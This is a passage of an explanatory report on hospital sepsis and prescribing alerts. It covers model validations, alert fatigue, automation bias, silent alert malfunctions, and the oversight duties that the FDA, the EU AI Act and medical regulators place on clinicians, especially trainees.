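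| | Threshold of 9 | Higher threshold, set for 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Septic patients flagged | 24 | 17 |
| Septic patients missed | 5 | 12 |
| False alerts | 187 | 70 |
| Positive predictive value | 11% | 20% |

Raising the threshold spares staff 117 false alerts but misses seven more septic patients, or about one for every 17 false alerts avoided. The hospital should choose the lower threshold if the benefit of flagging one more septic patient outweighs the harm of 17 false alerts. That harm includes lost staff time, unnecessary antibiotics, and any loss of attention to later alerts, though the last is much harder to measure.

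The higher threshold could help more septic patients, even though it detects fewer, if staff pay more attention to its alerts. For example, if staff trusted the higher threshold more, they might respond properly to 80% of its correct alerts, but only half of those at the lower one. They would then respond properly to about 14 of the 17 septic patients detected at the higher threshold, and 12 of the 24 detected at the lower one. These response rates are invented, but they show why a hospital can't choose a threshold from sensitivity and specificity alone.

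In Dutta and colleagues' study, at least half of the alerts were false at every threshold (a positive predictive value of 50% or less), even at high scores that few patients reached.

### What later validations found

The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 at three Boston-area hospitals without first retraining it on local data. The table compares these results with those of the other validations, counting each patient or visit once.

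| Validation | Version | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | False alerts per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | 1 | 33% | 12% | 7 |
| Houston, 2023, sepsis within 6 hours (Ostermayer and colleagues) | 1 | 14.7% | 7.6% | 12 |
| Four US health systems, 2023–25 (Wong and colleagues) | 2, locally trained | 60% (fixed) | 13–26% | 3–7 |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 (Dutta and colleagues) | 2, locally trained | 60% (fixed) | 20% | 4 |
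| Boston area, 2024 (Tuttle and colleagues) | 2, not locally trained | 62% | 14.5% | 6 |

Version 2 outperformed version 1 at all four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study, but about three-quarters or more of version 2's alerts were still false. At the same sensitivity, version 1's positive predictive value was only 7% to 14%. According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2.

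The score threshold that gave 60% sensitivity also differed between hospitals. It was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more false alerts or miss far more patients than it expected.

An alert can be correct and still come too late. When Ostermayer and colleagues extended the window to the whole hospital visit, the positive predictive value in Houston rose to 31.4%, but in half of the septic patients with an alert, the alert came after sepsis had begun.

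Counting each patient once also understates how many alerts clinicians see, because the software recalculates the score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly. Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts for every correct one when they counted by patient, but 24 when they counted each prediction and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Wong and colleagues estimated that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

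Hospitals can mute repeat alerts for a few hours. In Wong and colleagues' simulation, this greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false. Tuttle and colleagues found that the area under the curve fell from 0.62 to 0.53 with an eight-hour mute. An early false alert can start the mute, which then suppresses a later alert when the patient is about to become septic.

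These validations may overstate the model's accuracy where its alerts were live. The researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics. If a false alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the patient may count as septic and the alert as correct. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the scores hidden from clinicians.

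### Justified and careless overrides

An override is justified when the clinician has considered the alert and has a good reason to reject it, such as that a patient's fast pulse may come from pain after an operation. An override is careless when the clinician dismisses the alert without considering it. The patient's outcome doesn't distinguish the two, since a doctor who dismissed every alert in the Michigan table without reading it would be right about sepsis 87% of the time.

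The best-known override rates are for drug alerts. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji and colleagues, 2018) examined three years of alerts at one teaching hospital, where clinicians overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Across all the types of alert studied, about 60% of overrides were appropriate. A high override rate may therefore reflect the quality of the alerts more than the judgment of the clinicians who dismiss them.

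For sepsis alerts, researchers have more often measured whether anyone acted afterwards. In *Blood Culture Ordering After Sepsis Alerts and Subsequent Patient Outcomes*, Li, Rathnayake and colleagues studied 4,092 patients who had an alert at a Sydney hospital between December 2014 and June 2016. Guidelines recommend a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, when clinicians suspect sepsis. Clinicians ordered no culture after the alert for 83.4% of these patients, and ordered one within six hours for only 5.7%.

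Most of this inaction was probably reasonable. Of the 3,413 patients without a culture, 3,156 were never diagnosed with sepsis. The other 257 were, and 36 of them died in hospital. Li and colleagues excluded anyone who had a culture before the alert, so earlier testing does not explain the missing cultures.

The 257 cases don't prove that clinicians were careless. The data don't show whether a clinician examined the patient and reasonably decided to wait, or whether the patient received antibiotics without a culture. The number may also be too low, because doctors are less likely to diagnose sepsis in a patient they have not tested for infection. To separate justified overrides from careless ones, researchers would need to know what the clinician checked and found at the time.

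### Whether sepsis alerts change care

An accurate alert helps only if someone treats the patient sooner or differently because of it. A randomised evaluation at Stanford tested this with 1,123 ward patients between November 2014 and March 2015. When patients met the criteria for severe sepsis, clinicians received an alert for one group and gave the other usual care. Similar shares of the two groups, 35% and 37%, had new antibiotic orders within three hours. Deaths, long stays and transfers to intensive care did not differ significantly either.

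The 2026 review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a later trial by Scott and colleagues, in which alerts for septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, were switched on in a random order. The shares of patients who received early treatment were 39.0% and 38.9%, again almost no difference.

*Impact of an emergency department electronic sepsis surveillance system on patient mortality* (Austrian, Jamin and colleagues, 2017) compared emergency patients with severe sepsis before and after a hospital introduced an alert. The alert had a sensitivity of 80.4% and a positive predictive value of 14.6%, which means about six false alerts for each correct one. Patients' stays became shorter, but mortality did not change.

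Non-randomised comparisons can mislead in either direction. *Do Customized Electronic Health Records-Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians Treat Suspected Sepsis*, by Shimabukuro, Kangelaris and colleagues, examined 7,084 emergency patients at the University of California San Francisco. Patients whose alert came before the antibiotic order got antibiotics a median of 0.9 hours later than those whose alert came afterwards. Doctors who recognise sepsis quickly may order antibiotics before the software has enough data to react, so the second group includes many of the patients they treated fastest. The difference therefore doesn't show that the alert delayed treatment.

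Other before-and-after studies report large benefits. Cull and colleagues, cited by Dutta and colleagues, found 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital after the introduction of an alert based on Epic's model. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and a hospital campaigning for better sepsis care may start to diagnose milder cases, which can lower mortality among diagnosed patients even if the same number of people die. The BMJ news report *Sepsis* (Torjesen, 2019) describes another study in which deaths and hospital stays fell after a digital system began to notify nurses of possible sepsis. The system used the St John's algorithm, a version of which also produced the alerts in Sydney.

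Some newer evidence is more encouraging. A before-and-after study of COMPOSER, a deep-learning model used in emergency departments at UC San Diego, reported that mortality among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points. The SCREEN trial provides stronger evidence because it randomised the order in which hospital wards in Saudi Arabia turned on their alerts. Among about 60,000 patients, 90-day mortality was lower with the alerts on. The Critical Care Reviews summary of the trial describes the earlier evidence on mortality as inconsistent and often non-randomised. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, included 22 studies, only one of them randomised.

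The difference may lie partly in what staff do after an alert. Gallo and colleagues, whose study is also in the review of nursing-related research, evaluated an alert for deteriorating patients that prompted a nurse and a doctor to discuss the patient. They compared patients just above and just below the alert threshold, who should be very similar. The alert and discussion reduced the share who needed an escalation of care by 10.4 percentage points. The study can't separate their effects, but a required conversation makes it harder to dismiss an alert unread.

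### What false alerts teach a trainee

A new doctor may see a long run of false alerts before the first correct one. If 12% of alerts are correct and alerts are independent, the chance that the first ten are all false is 0.88¹⁰, or about 28%. If only 4% are correct, the chance is about 66%. A doctor who sees ten false alerts in a row could learn to expect that nothing happens when they click "dismiss".

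Learning to give such alerts little weight is partly sensible, since a trainee who took every one as proof of sepsis would give many patients unnecessary antibiotics. But the trainee may also stop reading the alerts, or start dismissing more accurate ones too. Trainees also learn little about sepsis by clicking past an alert. Unlike the first-year doctor who diagnosed heart failure, a trainee who dismisses an alert unread has made no judgement to correct, and may have finished the shift before anyone discovers the infection.

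At Penn State, 62.5% of the 80 trainees who knew the sepsis alert said it fired often enough to cause alert fatigue, and 77.5% found it unhelpful. Hijjawi and Ssentongo asked the 67 trainees who were dissatisfied with the alert or its treatment advice to explain why. About three-quarters said it fired for patients without sepsis, and more than two-thirds said it fired for patients already on treatment. About 88% of this group supported switching it off temporarily. Just over half of all respondents still thought a well-designed tool could improve care, so they objected largely to this alert rather than to alerts in general.

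The survey took place in March 2022, and only 92 of 673 trainees replied. Those most annoyed by the alert may have been the most likely to answer. The survey also recorded opinions rather than actions, and people who complain of alert fatigue may still check their patients carefully.

Nurses who receive an alert first may instead have to decide whether to call a doctor who has already heard several false alarms that night. A newly qualified nurse might pass on every alert to be safe, or hold back for fear of seeming unable to tell who is ill. Ostermayer and colleagues suggest that hospitals evaluate separate thresholds for nurses and doctors, which makes sense if having a nurse check is less disruptive than interrupting a doctor.

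None of these validations or trials reports how trainees responded compared with senior staff, and Hijjawi and Ssentongo did not compare trainees by year, so it is unclear whether trainees dismiss more alerts than their seniors or whether their attention declines over the first months of work. They might dismiss fewer because they feel less able to overrule the software. Hospitals could investigate this by following new doctors and nurses through their first year and recording how long they keep each alert open and whether they then examine the patient. Reviewers could also judge a sample of the overrides from the information available at the time.

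## When an alerting system stays silent

A missing alert is harder to notice than a false one. A clinician can check and reject a false alert, but when no alert appears, nothing on the screen prompts a check, which is how omission errors begin. In the University of Michigan's validation of the Epic Sepsis Model, two-thirds of the patients with sepsis had no alert.

### Four causes of silence

Suppose a first-year doctor opens a patient's chart during a night shift and sees no sepsis alert. There are four possible explanations.

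| Cause | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is wrong | The patient does not have sepsis | The patient stays well |
| The software missed the patient | The patient has sepsis, but the score is below the hospital's threshold | An examination or further tests |
| The problem lies outside what the software checks | The patient has a clot in the lung | Knowing what the software covers |
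| The software is broken or offline | An update has disabled the alert | Testing the alert, or counting how often it appears |

All four look the same because the software displays a message only when a rule or score gives a positive result. The screen is blank whether a check found nothing or never ran. A status line such as "sepsis score updated 03:15, all data present" would help the doctor recognise a broken system, but it wouldn't help him tell a healthy patient from a sick one the software missed, because both get a low score. For that he needs other information, such as what he finds at the bedside.

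The software can miss almost any problem if it lacks the relevant data, as with the ibuprofen that the breathless woman bought at a supermarket. If a hospital mutes repeat alerts, a chart may also show no alert because one already appeared earlier in the shift.

### What the absence of an alert is worth

In the Michigan figures for 1,000 inpatients, 47 of the 819 patients without an alert had sepsis. Their risk was 5.7%, only 1.3 percentage points below the 7% for all patients.

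A doctor who has examined a patient may start from a much higher risk than the average. The effect of silence is then easiest to calculate in odds, which are the chance of having the condition divided by the chance of not having it:

odds after no alert = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

With Michigan's sensitivity of 33% and specificity of 83%, the absence of an alert multiplies the odds of sepsis by about 0.81. If the doctor thinks a patient has a 30% chance of sepsis, the absence of an alert should lower that estimate to about 26%, which would seldom change the treatment. If the score's sensitivity and specificity were both 80%, the factor would be 0.25, and the estimate would fall from 30% to about 10%. Both calculations assume that the score works as well for this patient as for others.

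If the software has stopped working, its silence carries no information and the risk stays at 30%. A doctor who doesn't know it has stopped would underestimate the risk by 4 percentage points with the weaker score and by 20 with the stronger one. The better the alert, therefore, the more its unnoticed failure misleads clinicians.

### Prescribing with alerts that fail

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested what happens when a usually helpful alert does not appear. In a simulated prescribing system, 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study each worked through nine invented cases. Each case had a short patient history and a list of three or eight drugs to prescribe, one of which was unsafe for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine planted errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three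 as significant. Students had to prescribe every drug except those they believed to be wrong.

The students had no decision support in three cases, correct alerts in three, and failing alerts in three. When the alerts failed, no alert appeared for the unsafe drug, and a false one appeared for a safe drug. The researchers told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should "always double check" with the built-in drug reference. In the cases without support, students knew the software was not checking for errors.

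| Share of cases in which students | No support | Correct alerts | Failing alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the planted error | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Unlike the mammography experiment, this one also measured performance without advice, so it shows that students did worse with failing alerts than with no alerts. They caught the planted error in 50.9% of cases without support but in only 22.2% with failing alerts. The failing alerts therefore led them to miss more than half of the errors they would probably have caught alone.

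Correct alerts had an even larger effect in the other direction. If students responded in the same way however often the alerts failed, decision support would reduce missed errors overall as long as it flagged at least a share p of them:

p × 8.3 + (1 − p) × 77.8 = 49.1, so p = 28.7 ÷ 69.5 ≈ 41%

Software that flagged 90% of errors would reduce the share that students missed from 49% to about 15%. Around half of the errors they still missed would be among the tenth that the software didn't flag. Lyell and colleagues point out that people tend to rely more on software that is seldom wrong, so the true figure might be worse.

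The students also believed most of the false alerts, whereas clinicians in hospitals often override drug alerts. The students had little experience of such software (only seven of the 120 had any training in electronic prescribing), and the researchers had just told them that the alerts were highly accurate. Trainees may at first trust alerts too much and later learn to dismiss them, but a single session can't show that change.

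### Missing and false alerts together

The experiment does not isolate the effect of silence, because every missing alert came with a false alert about another drug. Since each case contained exactly one real error, students may have come to expect one problem per list and stopped looking once they had dealt with the drug named in the alert. The false alert could also have had the opposite effect, because a student who looked it up and found it was wrong had a reason to check the other drugs more carefully. The increase of 28.7 percentage points in missed errors is the combined effect of both failures. To separate them, the researchers would have needed additional cases with no alert for the unsafe drug and no false alert.

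The alerts also failed in half of the cases with decision support, far more often than a hospital would accept. Students who noticed this may have become more careful than they would be on a ward, where a rare failure could surprise them. On the other hand, no real patient was at risk, and no pharmacist, nurse or similar colleague was there to catch the mistake.

Lyell's team expected interruptions and longer drug lists to make students rely more on the alerts. In some cases, they interrupted students with a dose calculation, but neither the interruptions nor the longer lists had a detectable effect on automation bias. Students could still see their partly completed orders on the screen after an interruption, which may have made it easy to resume. A doctor called away to another patient might find resuming harder.

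### What the students checked

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) uses computer logs from the same experiment but excludes the interrupted cases. The logs recorded which drugs students looked up and how long they spent reading. In cases where students used the drug reference, they spent 34.0% of their time on it when they had no decision support, 26.6% when the alerts failed and 18.2% when the alerts were correct.

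Students were also less likely to look up the unsafe drug when its alert was missing than when they had no support. With correct alerts, they looked it up about as often as without support, presumably because the alert named the drug and linked to its page. Students seem to have used the alerts to choose what to check, so a drug without an alert got less attention.

Looking up the right drug made an error less likely but did not always prevent it. Without support, 35% of students missed the error despite opening the page they needed, compared with 46% with failing alerts. The paper calls this "looking-but-not-seeing". Some students may have skimmed the page, while others may have read it carefully without recognising that a warning applied to their patient.

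Students seem to have set aside about the same amount of time for checking the reference, however many drugs were on the list. They spent 33.6% of their time on it with three drugs and 19.5% with eight. Multiplying these shares by the median time per case gives about a minute in both situations, or roughly 18 seconds per drug on the short lists and 8 on the long ones.

Reduced checking probably caused some of the errors, but the logs are not enough to prove it. Students who knew more about drugs were probably better at choosing what to look up and at understanding what they read. The instructions may also explain part of the difference in reading time. In the cases without support, the researchers told students to use the reference because the software would not catch errors, which was a stronger prompt than general advice to double-check.

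Another analysis of the experiment, which the same paper summarises, examined cognitive load, the mental effort that a task demands. Students who missed errors had a lower load than students who caught them. Their load may have been lower because they left the checking to the software. The finding counts against overload as the main reason students missed errors, at least in a quiet room with one patient at a time.

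Telling these students to double-check was not enough. Lyell and colleagues say that earlier attempts to reduce automation bias, including training about the bias and prompts to verify, also had little success.

### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One involved amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that can disturb the thyroid gland. The hospital's software was supposed to remind doctors to order a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the reminder's rule, which still applied only to code 40.

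Patients who were already taking amiodarone kept the old code and continued to trigger reminders. Patients who started the drug after the change would not have needed a reminder for a year anyway, so at first no reminders were missing. The number of reminders then fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug. In February 2013, Wright was demonstrating the software when the reminder failed to appear for several test patients. Staff corrected the rule the next day. By then, the software had failed to produce an estimated 9,774 reminders.

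After this chance discovery, the team charted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had appeared over the years. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had been missing for 850 days, although similar reminders for children aged one, three and four had continued. Someone had added conditions about sex and smoking to the rule, apparently by accident, and left their values blank. No child could meet the blank conditions, so the reminder stopped appearing. The researchers estimate that 176,708 reminders failed to appear, but the number of children was much smaller because the software could repeat a reminder several times during one visit.

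The other two malfunctions produced too many alerts, and staff noticed quickly. After a software upgrade, the chart of a healthy two-month-old boy showed recommendations for a mammogram and a cervical smear. Many users complained immediately, and the hospital fixed the problem within days. In the other case, the software recommended aspirin or similar drugs to patients who were already taking them. Users began to report it almost at once, although staff took several weeks to find the cause. Doctors can see that a mammogram makes no sense for a baby boy, but they would notice a missing reminder only if they remembered that it was due.

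Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee clinical software at US hospitals. Twenty-seven said their organisation had experienced a malfunction. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users and only six from reports on how the software was performing. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so the survey can't show how common malfunctions are. But if most hospitals depend on users' complaints, they probably know about far more of their false alerts than their missing ones.

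*Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) examined five years of records for 226 alerts in Epic's software at Oregon Health & Science University. An expert looked at a chart of each alert's records and found 21 alerts with unusual patterns. Four were malfunctions, eight were expected changes, and the team could not explain the other nine. Neither users nor the hospital's analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions.

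Three of the four had silenced an alert:

- Staff switched off a reminder about flu vaccination at the end of each season and forgot to switch it back on for two winters.
- A reminder to record the height of blood cancer patients, which doctors need to calculate many chemotherapy doses, stopped when the hospital closed the department that the rule named.
- An alert that directed doctors to the correct order form for enoxaparin, a blood thinner, almost disappeared after a change to the hospital's drug list.

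The researchers also tested control charts, which flag a count that strays too far from its usual range. The charts detected 18 of the 19 unusual patterns that the expert had found among alerts with enough data. They also flagged 44 alerts that the expert considered normal, for a positive predictive value of 29%. Staff who monitor alerts this way would have to deal with many false alarms, but checking 62 charts from five years is much less work than answering thousands of sepsis alerts.

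Similar failures occur elsewhere. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues) reports 68 cases from 14 US sites that used several record systems. Missing alerts were common, though less so than false ones, and sites again discovered problems mainly through users' reports. At one medical centre, a reminder to check blood levels of carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, did not appear for patients on a newly approved brand because nobody had added the brand to the rule. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine further malfunctions involving the way a patient receives a drug, such as by mouth or as a cream. Some also led to missing alerts.

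These rules mostly failed because people wrote them incorrectly or changed something the rules depended on. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* also lists new clinical recommendations and changes in workflow and hospital policy among the causes. It links malfunctions to overrides, which can help staff find false alerts. Overrides can't help them find an alert that has stopped, because nobody can override an alert that doesn't appear.

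### Silence from a model that has drifted

A machine-learning model can become less accurate without anyone changing it because the patients or the way staff record information have changed, a problem known as drift. *When Silence Signals Safety* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Mora-Jiménez and Arguedas-Chacón, 2026) discusses what drift could mean for software that screens prescriptions before a pharmacist sees them. In some hospitals, such software ranks orders for pharmacist review and suppresses alerts it classes as low risk. An order without an alert may then get less human attention, so the same error could undermine both the software's check and the pharmacist's. The editorial presents an argument and no data of its own.

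Counting alerts would be a poor way to detect drift. The invented sepsis score with 80% sensitivity and specificity produced 40 correct alerts and 190 false ones. If its sensitivity fell to 60%, it would produce 30 correct alerts and the same 190 false ones. Total alerts would fall from 230 to 220, a drop of about 4% that staff could easily mistake for normal variation, while missed septic patients would double from 10 to 20. To detect this, a hospital would have to find out which patients without an alert turned out to have sepsis.

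### What harm these failures caused

None of these malfunction studies measured harm to patients. Wright and colleagues considered classifying their 68 cases by clinical impact but had too little information. The number of missing alerts is a poor measure of harm, because many doctors would have ordered a thyroid test without a reminder and others would have ignored the reminder.

The Boston failures could have provided better evidence. For more than two years, patients who had started amiodarone before the code changed could still trigger the reminder, while those who started afterwards could not. Researchers could have compared how many patients in each group had a thyroid test and how many developed thyroid disease that their doctors missed. They could also have checked whether lead testing fell among two-year-olds but not among one-year-olds, whose reminder still worked. The published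 investigation reports neither comparison.

*Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis, says that some serious clinical lapses linked to decision support have harmed patients. These lapses include both software faults and errors clinicians made because of a confusing screen, so the claim does not show how often missing alerts were the cause.

### An older man with a negative sepsis screen

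*Failed Interpretation of Screening Tool* (Cable, Murphy and Martin, 2017), a case commentary for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a death after a negative result from a screening tool that was apparently working as designed. An 88-year-old man came to an emergency department after two days of upper back pain. His oxygen level was low at 90%, and the doctor heard faint crackles in both lungs. A chest X-ray showed changes that could mean fluid or early pneumonia. His temperature, pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and white cell count were normal.

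The emergency physician considered heart failure and pneumonia. She thought about giving antibiotics but decided against it because the man looked well and had not "screened positive" on the hospital's new sepsis tool. The internist who admitted him also withheld antibiotics, partly because of the screening result, and prescribed a drug to remove excess fluid. By early the next morning, the man was confused, his blood pressure had dropped and his breathing was much worse. He then received antibiotics and went to intensive care. Tests found *E. coli* in his blood and sputum, and he died within the next four days.

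According to Cable and colleagues, the doctors treated a negative sepsis screen as if it ruled out infection. A patient can have an infection such as pneumonia for some time before it leads to sepsis. The doctors needed to know whether their patient had pneumonia, which the tool did not check for.

The tool may also have missed early sepsis. The commentary discusses two common sets of screening criteria, and neither would have flagged him on arrival. One counts abnormal temperature, pulse, breathing and white cells, and the other counts low blood pressure, fast breathing and confusion. Neither includes the oxygen level, his one clearly abnormal reading. Older patients are more likely to have an infection without the usual signs. In one study cited in the commentary, nearly half of older patients with sepsis had a weak fever response. A negative screen was therefore weaker evidence against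 sepsis in this man than it would have been in a younger patient.

He should have received a second, independent assessment when he was admitted. But the internist relied partly on the same screen as the emergency physician, so their agreement was less reassuring than it seemed. A trainee who joins a case late could easily make the same mistake by counting a colleague's opinion and the software's result as two pieces of evidence.

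The negative result delayed a treatment that the emergency physician had already considered. We can't tell from the case whether earlier antibiotics would have saved the patient, who was 88 and severely ill, and the commentary does not estimate his chance of survival with prompt treatment. The doctors were qualified, and the physician had listed pneumonia as a possibility before she turned to the screen. A trainee who had not thought of pneumonia would have had even less reason to question the result.

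Cable and colleagues recommend that hospitals present screening results in a way that makes this misunderstanding less likely, and teach staff that a sepsis screen is not a test for infection. For example, a result could read "no signs of sepsis at 22:00; does not rule out infection". A trainee would then at least know what the software had checked and when, which a blank screen does not show.

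## What regulators and hospitals expect of the clinician overseeing the system

Most rules on medical AI leave the final decision to a clinician, who is supposed to notice when the software is wrong. These rules rarely distinguish between a senior specialist and a first-year doctor.

### Four conditions for oversight

A clinician can oversee a system only if they can see its output and what that output is based on, know enough to judge it, have time to do so, and have the authority to reject it. If any of these four conditions is missing, a wrong recommendation will probably get through. If each condition held for 80% of wrong recommendations, independently of the others, all four would hold for only about 41% (0.8⁴).

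Consider the first-year doctor at three in the morning, with a sepsis alert for the breathless woman on his screen.

A clinician can learn little from a score of 60 alone. If the screen also shows that the patient's fast pulse and breathing raised the score, the clinician can consider what else might cause them. The clinician also needs to know if the software is missing the patient's blood count.

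To reject sepsis safely, he needs a better explanation for her condition, and he knows little about how pulmonary embolism typically presents. He might be right to doubt the alert and still not know what to do next.

Wong and colleagues estimated that there were 21 to 35 alerts for each case caught. If properly checking an alert took five minutes, the clinician would spend roughly two to three hours on checks for each case caught, while also having other patients to care for.

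**Authority.** He can dismiss the alert with a click. But if the nurse has rung him about it and the hospital's protocol recommends antibiotics, rejecting the alert may feel riskier than following it. He may expect to have to explain a missed infection, but not an unnecessary dose of antibiotics. A trainee's authority therefore depends partly on being able to ring a senior colleague who will support a reasonable decision to reject the advice.

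### When US software escapes device regulation

A 2016 US law excluded some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that is not legally binding. The full text, in a transcript by a regulatory consultancy, Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), lists four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

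- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as an ECG trace.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision or recommends options, without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

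Drug-interaction alerts can fall outside medical device regulation, but image detectors can't. Software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm also counts as a device, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the manufacturer explain what data the software uses, how it was developed, and how well it performed and in which patients. The output should also identify missing or unexpected data. In one of the guidance's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram was developed on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It fails the criterion because the manufacturer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the dataset or the variables that most influenced each recommendation.

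In the examples that pass, the FDA expects the user to have "sufficient time and training" to understand the evidence behind the advice. Its definition of a health professional covers anyone licensed, registered or certified to provide care, including nurses, pharmacists and physical therapists, regardless of experience. The criterion also concerns what the manufacturer intends the software to let users do, not what they actually do. A product could presumably pass even if few junior doctors opened the page that explains its advice, although the FDA says some developers may need to test usability.

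Under the FDA's guidance, software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the user is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The guidance also notes that automation bias increases when people must act quickly. According to the National Law Review, "time-critical" could cover many healthcare settings, so manufacturers still face some uncertainty.

A tool meant for unhurried use can also be used in a hurry. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, provided it meets the other criteria. A trainee might consult this software at night, with a deteriorating patient and no time to read the evidence. Because the software is less regulated, its safe use depends more on the trainee's judgement, which is hardest to exercise under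 that pressure.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, explain that medical AI counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for all medical software used to diagnose or treat individual patients. The deployer is the health system that makes the software available to staff.

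Article 14 mainly requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Awareness may not be enough, since the students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment were warned to double-check and still missed most unflagged errors.

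Article 26 requires a hospital, as the deployer, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system poses a risk. The article does not explicitly require that overseers be given enough time, although a hospital could reasonably treat time as part of "support". It also seems to let a hospital name a department head as overseer while a trainee on the ward decides whether to accept each recommendation.

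*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because technical standards and national assessment arrangements were late. It did not reword either article.

| Duty | Systems covered | Date it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | All AI systems | 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Oversight and deployer duties (Articles 14 and 26) | High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as triage of emergency patients | 2 December 2027 |
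| The same | High-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Most of the diagnostic software that trainees use will therefore fall under the 2028 date, a year later than Kourounis and colleagues expected in April 2026. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. So a private hospital could install a diagnostic tool in July 2028 and, if the design stayed the same, never have to comply with Article 26 when using it.

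The European Union also allowed the Commission to limit some duties for products whose own safety laws give equivalent or better protection. The Commission could use this power to ease Article 14's design rules for medical devices, but the power does not cover Article 26, so hospitals would still have to assign competent overseers.

Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff. They must now take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission had proposed removing the direct duty altogether, but the European Parliament refused.

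The measures must still take account of people's experience and training. They cover anyone who uses AI on the organisation's behalf, which probably includes students on placement. A hospital that gives a new doctor and a senior radiologist the same short course would struggle to show that it had considered their experience, but it does not have to show that the new doctor can recognise a wrong answer.

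### Who answers for the decision

The General Medical Council (GMC), which sets professional standards for doctors in the UK, says in *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* that doctors are responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. They must work within the limits of their competence and raise concerns if a system may put patients at risk. Developers and employers remain responsible for their part in creating, testing and updating the technology.

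Under the Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026), doctors should check AI output for accuracy as far as is reasonably practicable and confirm that it suits the individual patient. If their employer or professional body hasn't approved the tool, they must take reasonable steps to satisfy themselves that it is safe. This would apply to a trainee using an unapproved chatbot on a personal phone.

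Neither document has a separate rule for trainees, so a registered first-year doctor answers for a decision in the same way as a consultant. The New Zealand guidance says that doctors should use AI only where they are "skilled, trained and competent" and can interpret its output accurately. A strict reading would keep trainees from using AI for the tasks they are learning. Under a more workable reading, trainees could use it with enough supervision to make up for the competence they lack, but the guidance does not say so.

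Both regulators hold doctors responsible whether they follow the AI's advice or reject it. In New Zealand, doctors should note in the patient's record that AI influenced a decision. They should also give their reasons if they reject a recommendation and this has significant implications for the patient, or if their use of AI is outside usual practice. They don't have to explain why they followed a recommendation in ordinary use. Recording the reasons for a rejection protects patients and helps colleagues, but it also makes disagreeing slightly more work than agreeing, especially for a tired trainee. A hospital could correct this by asking for a brief reason in both cases when the stakes are high.

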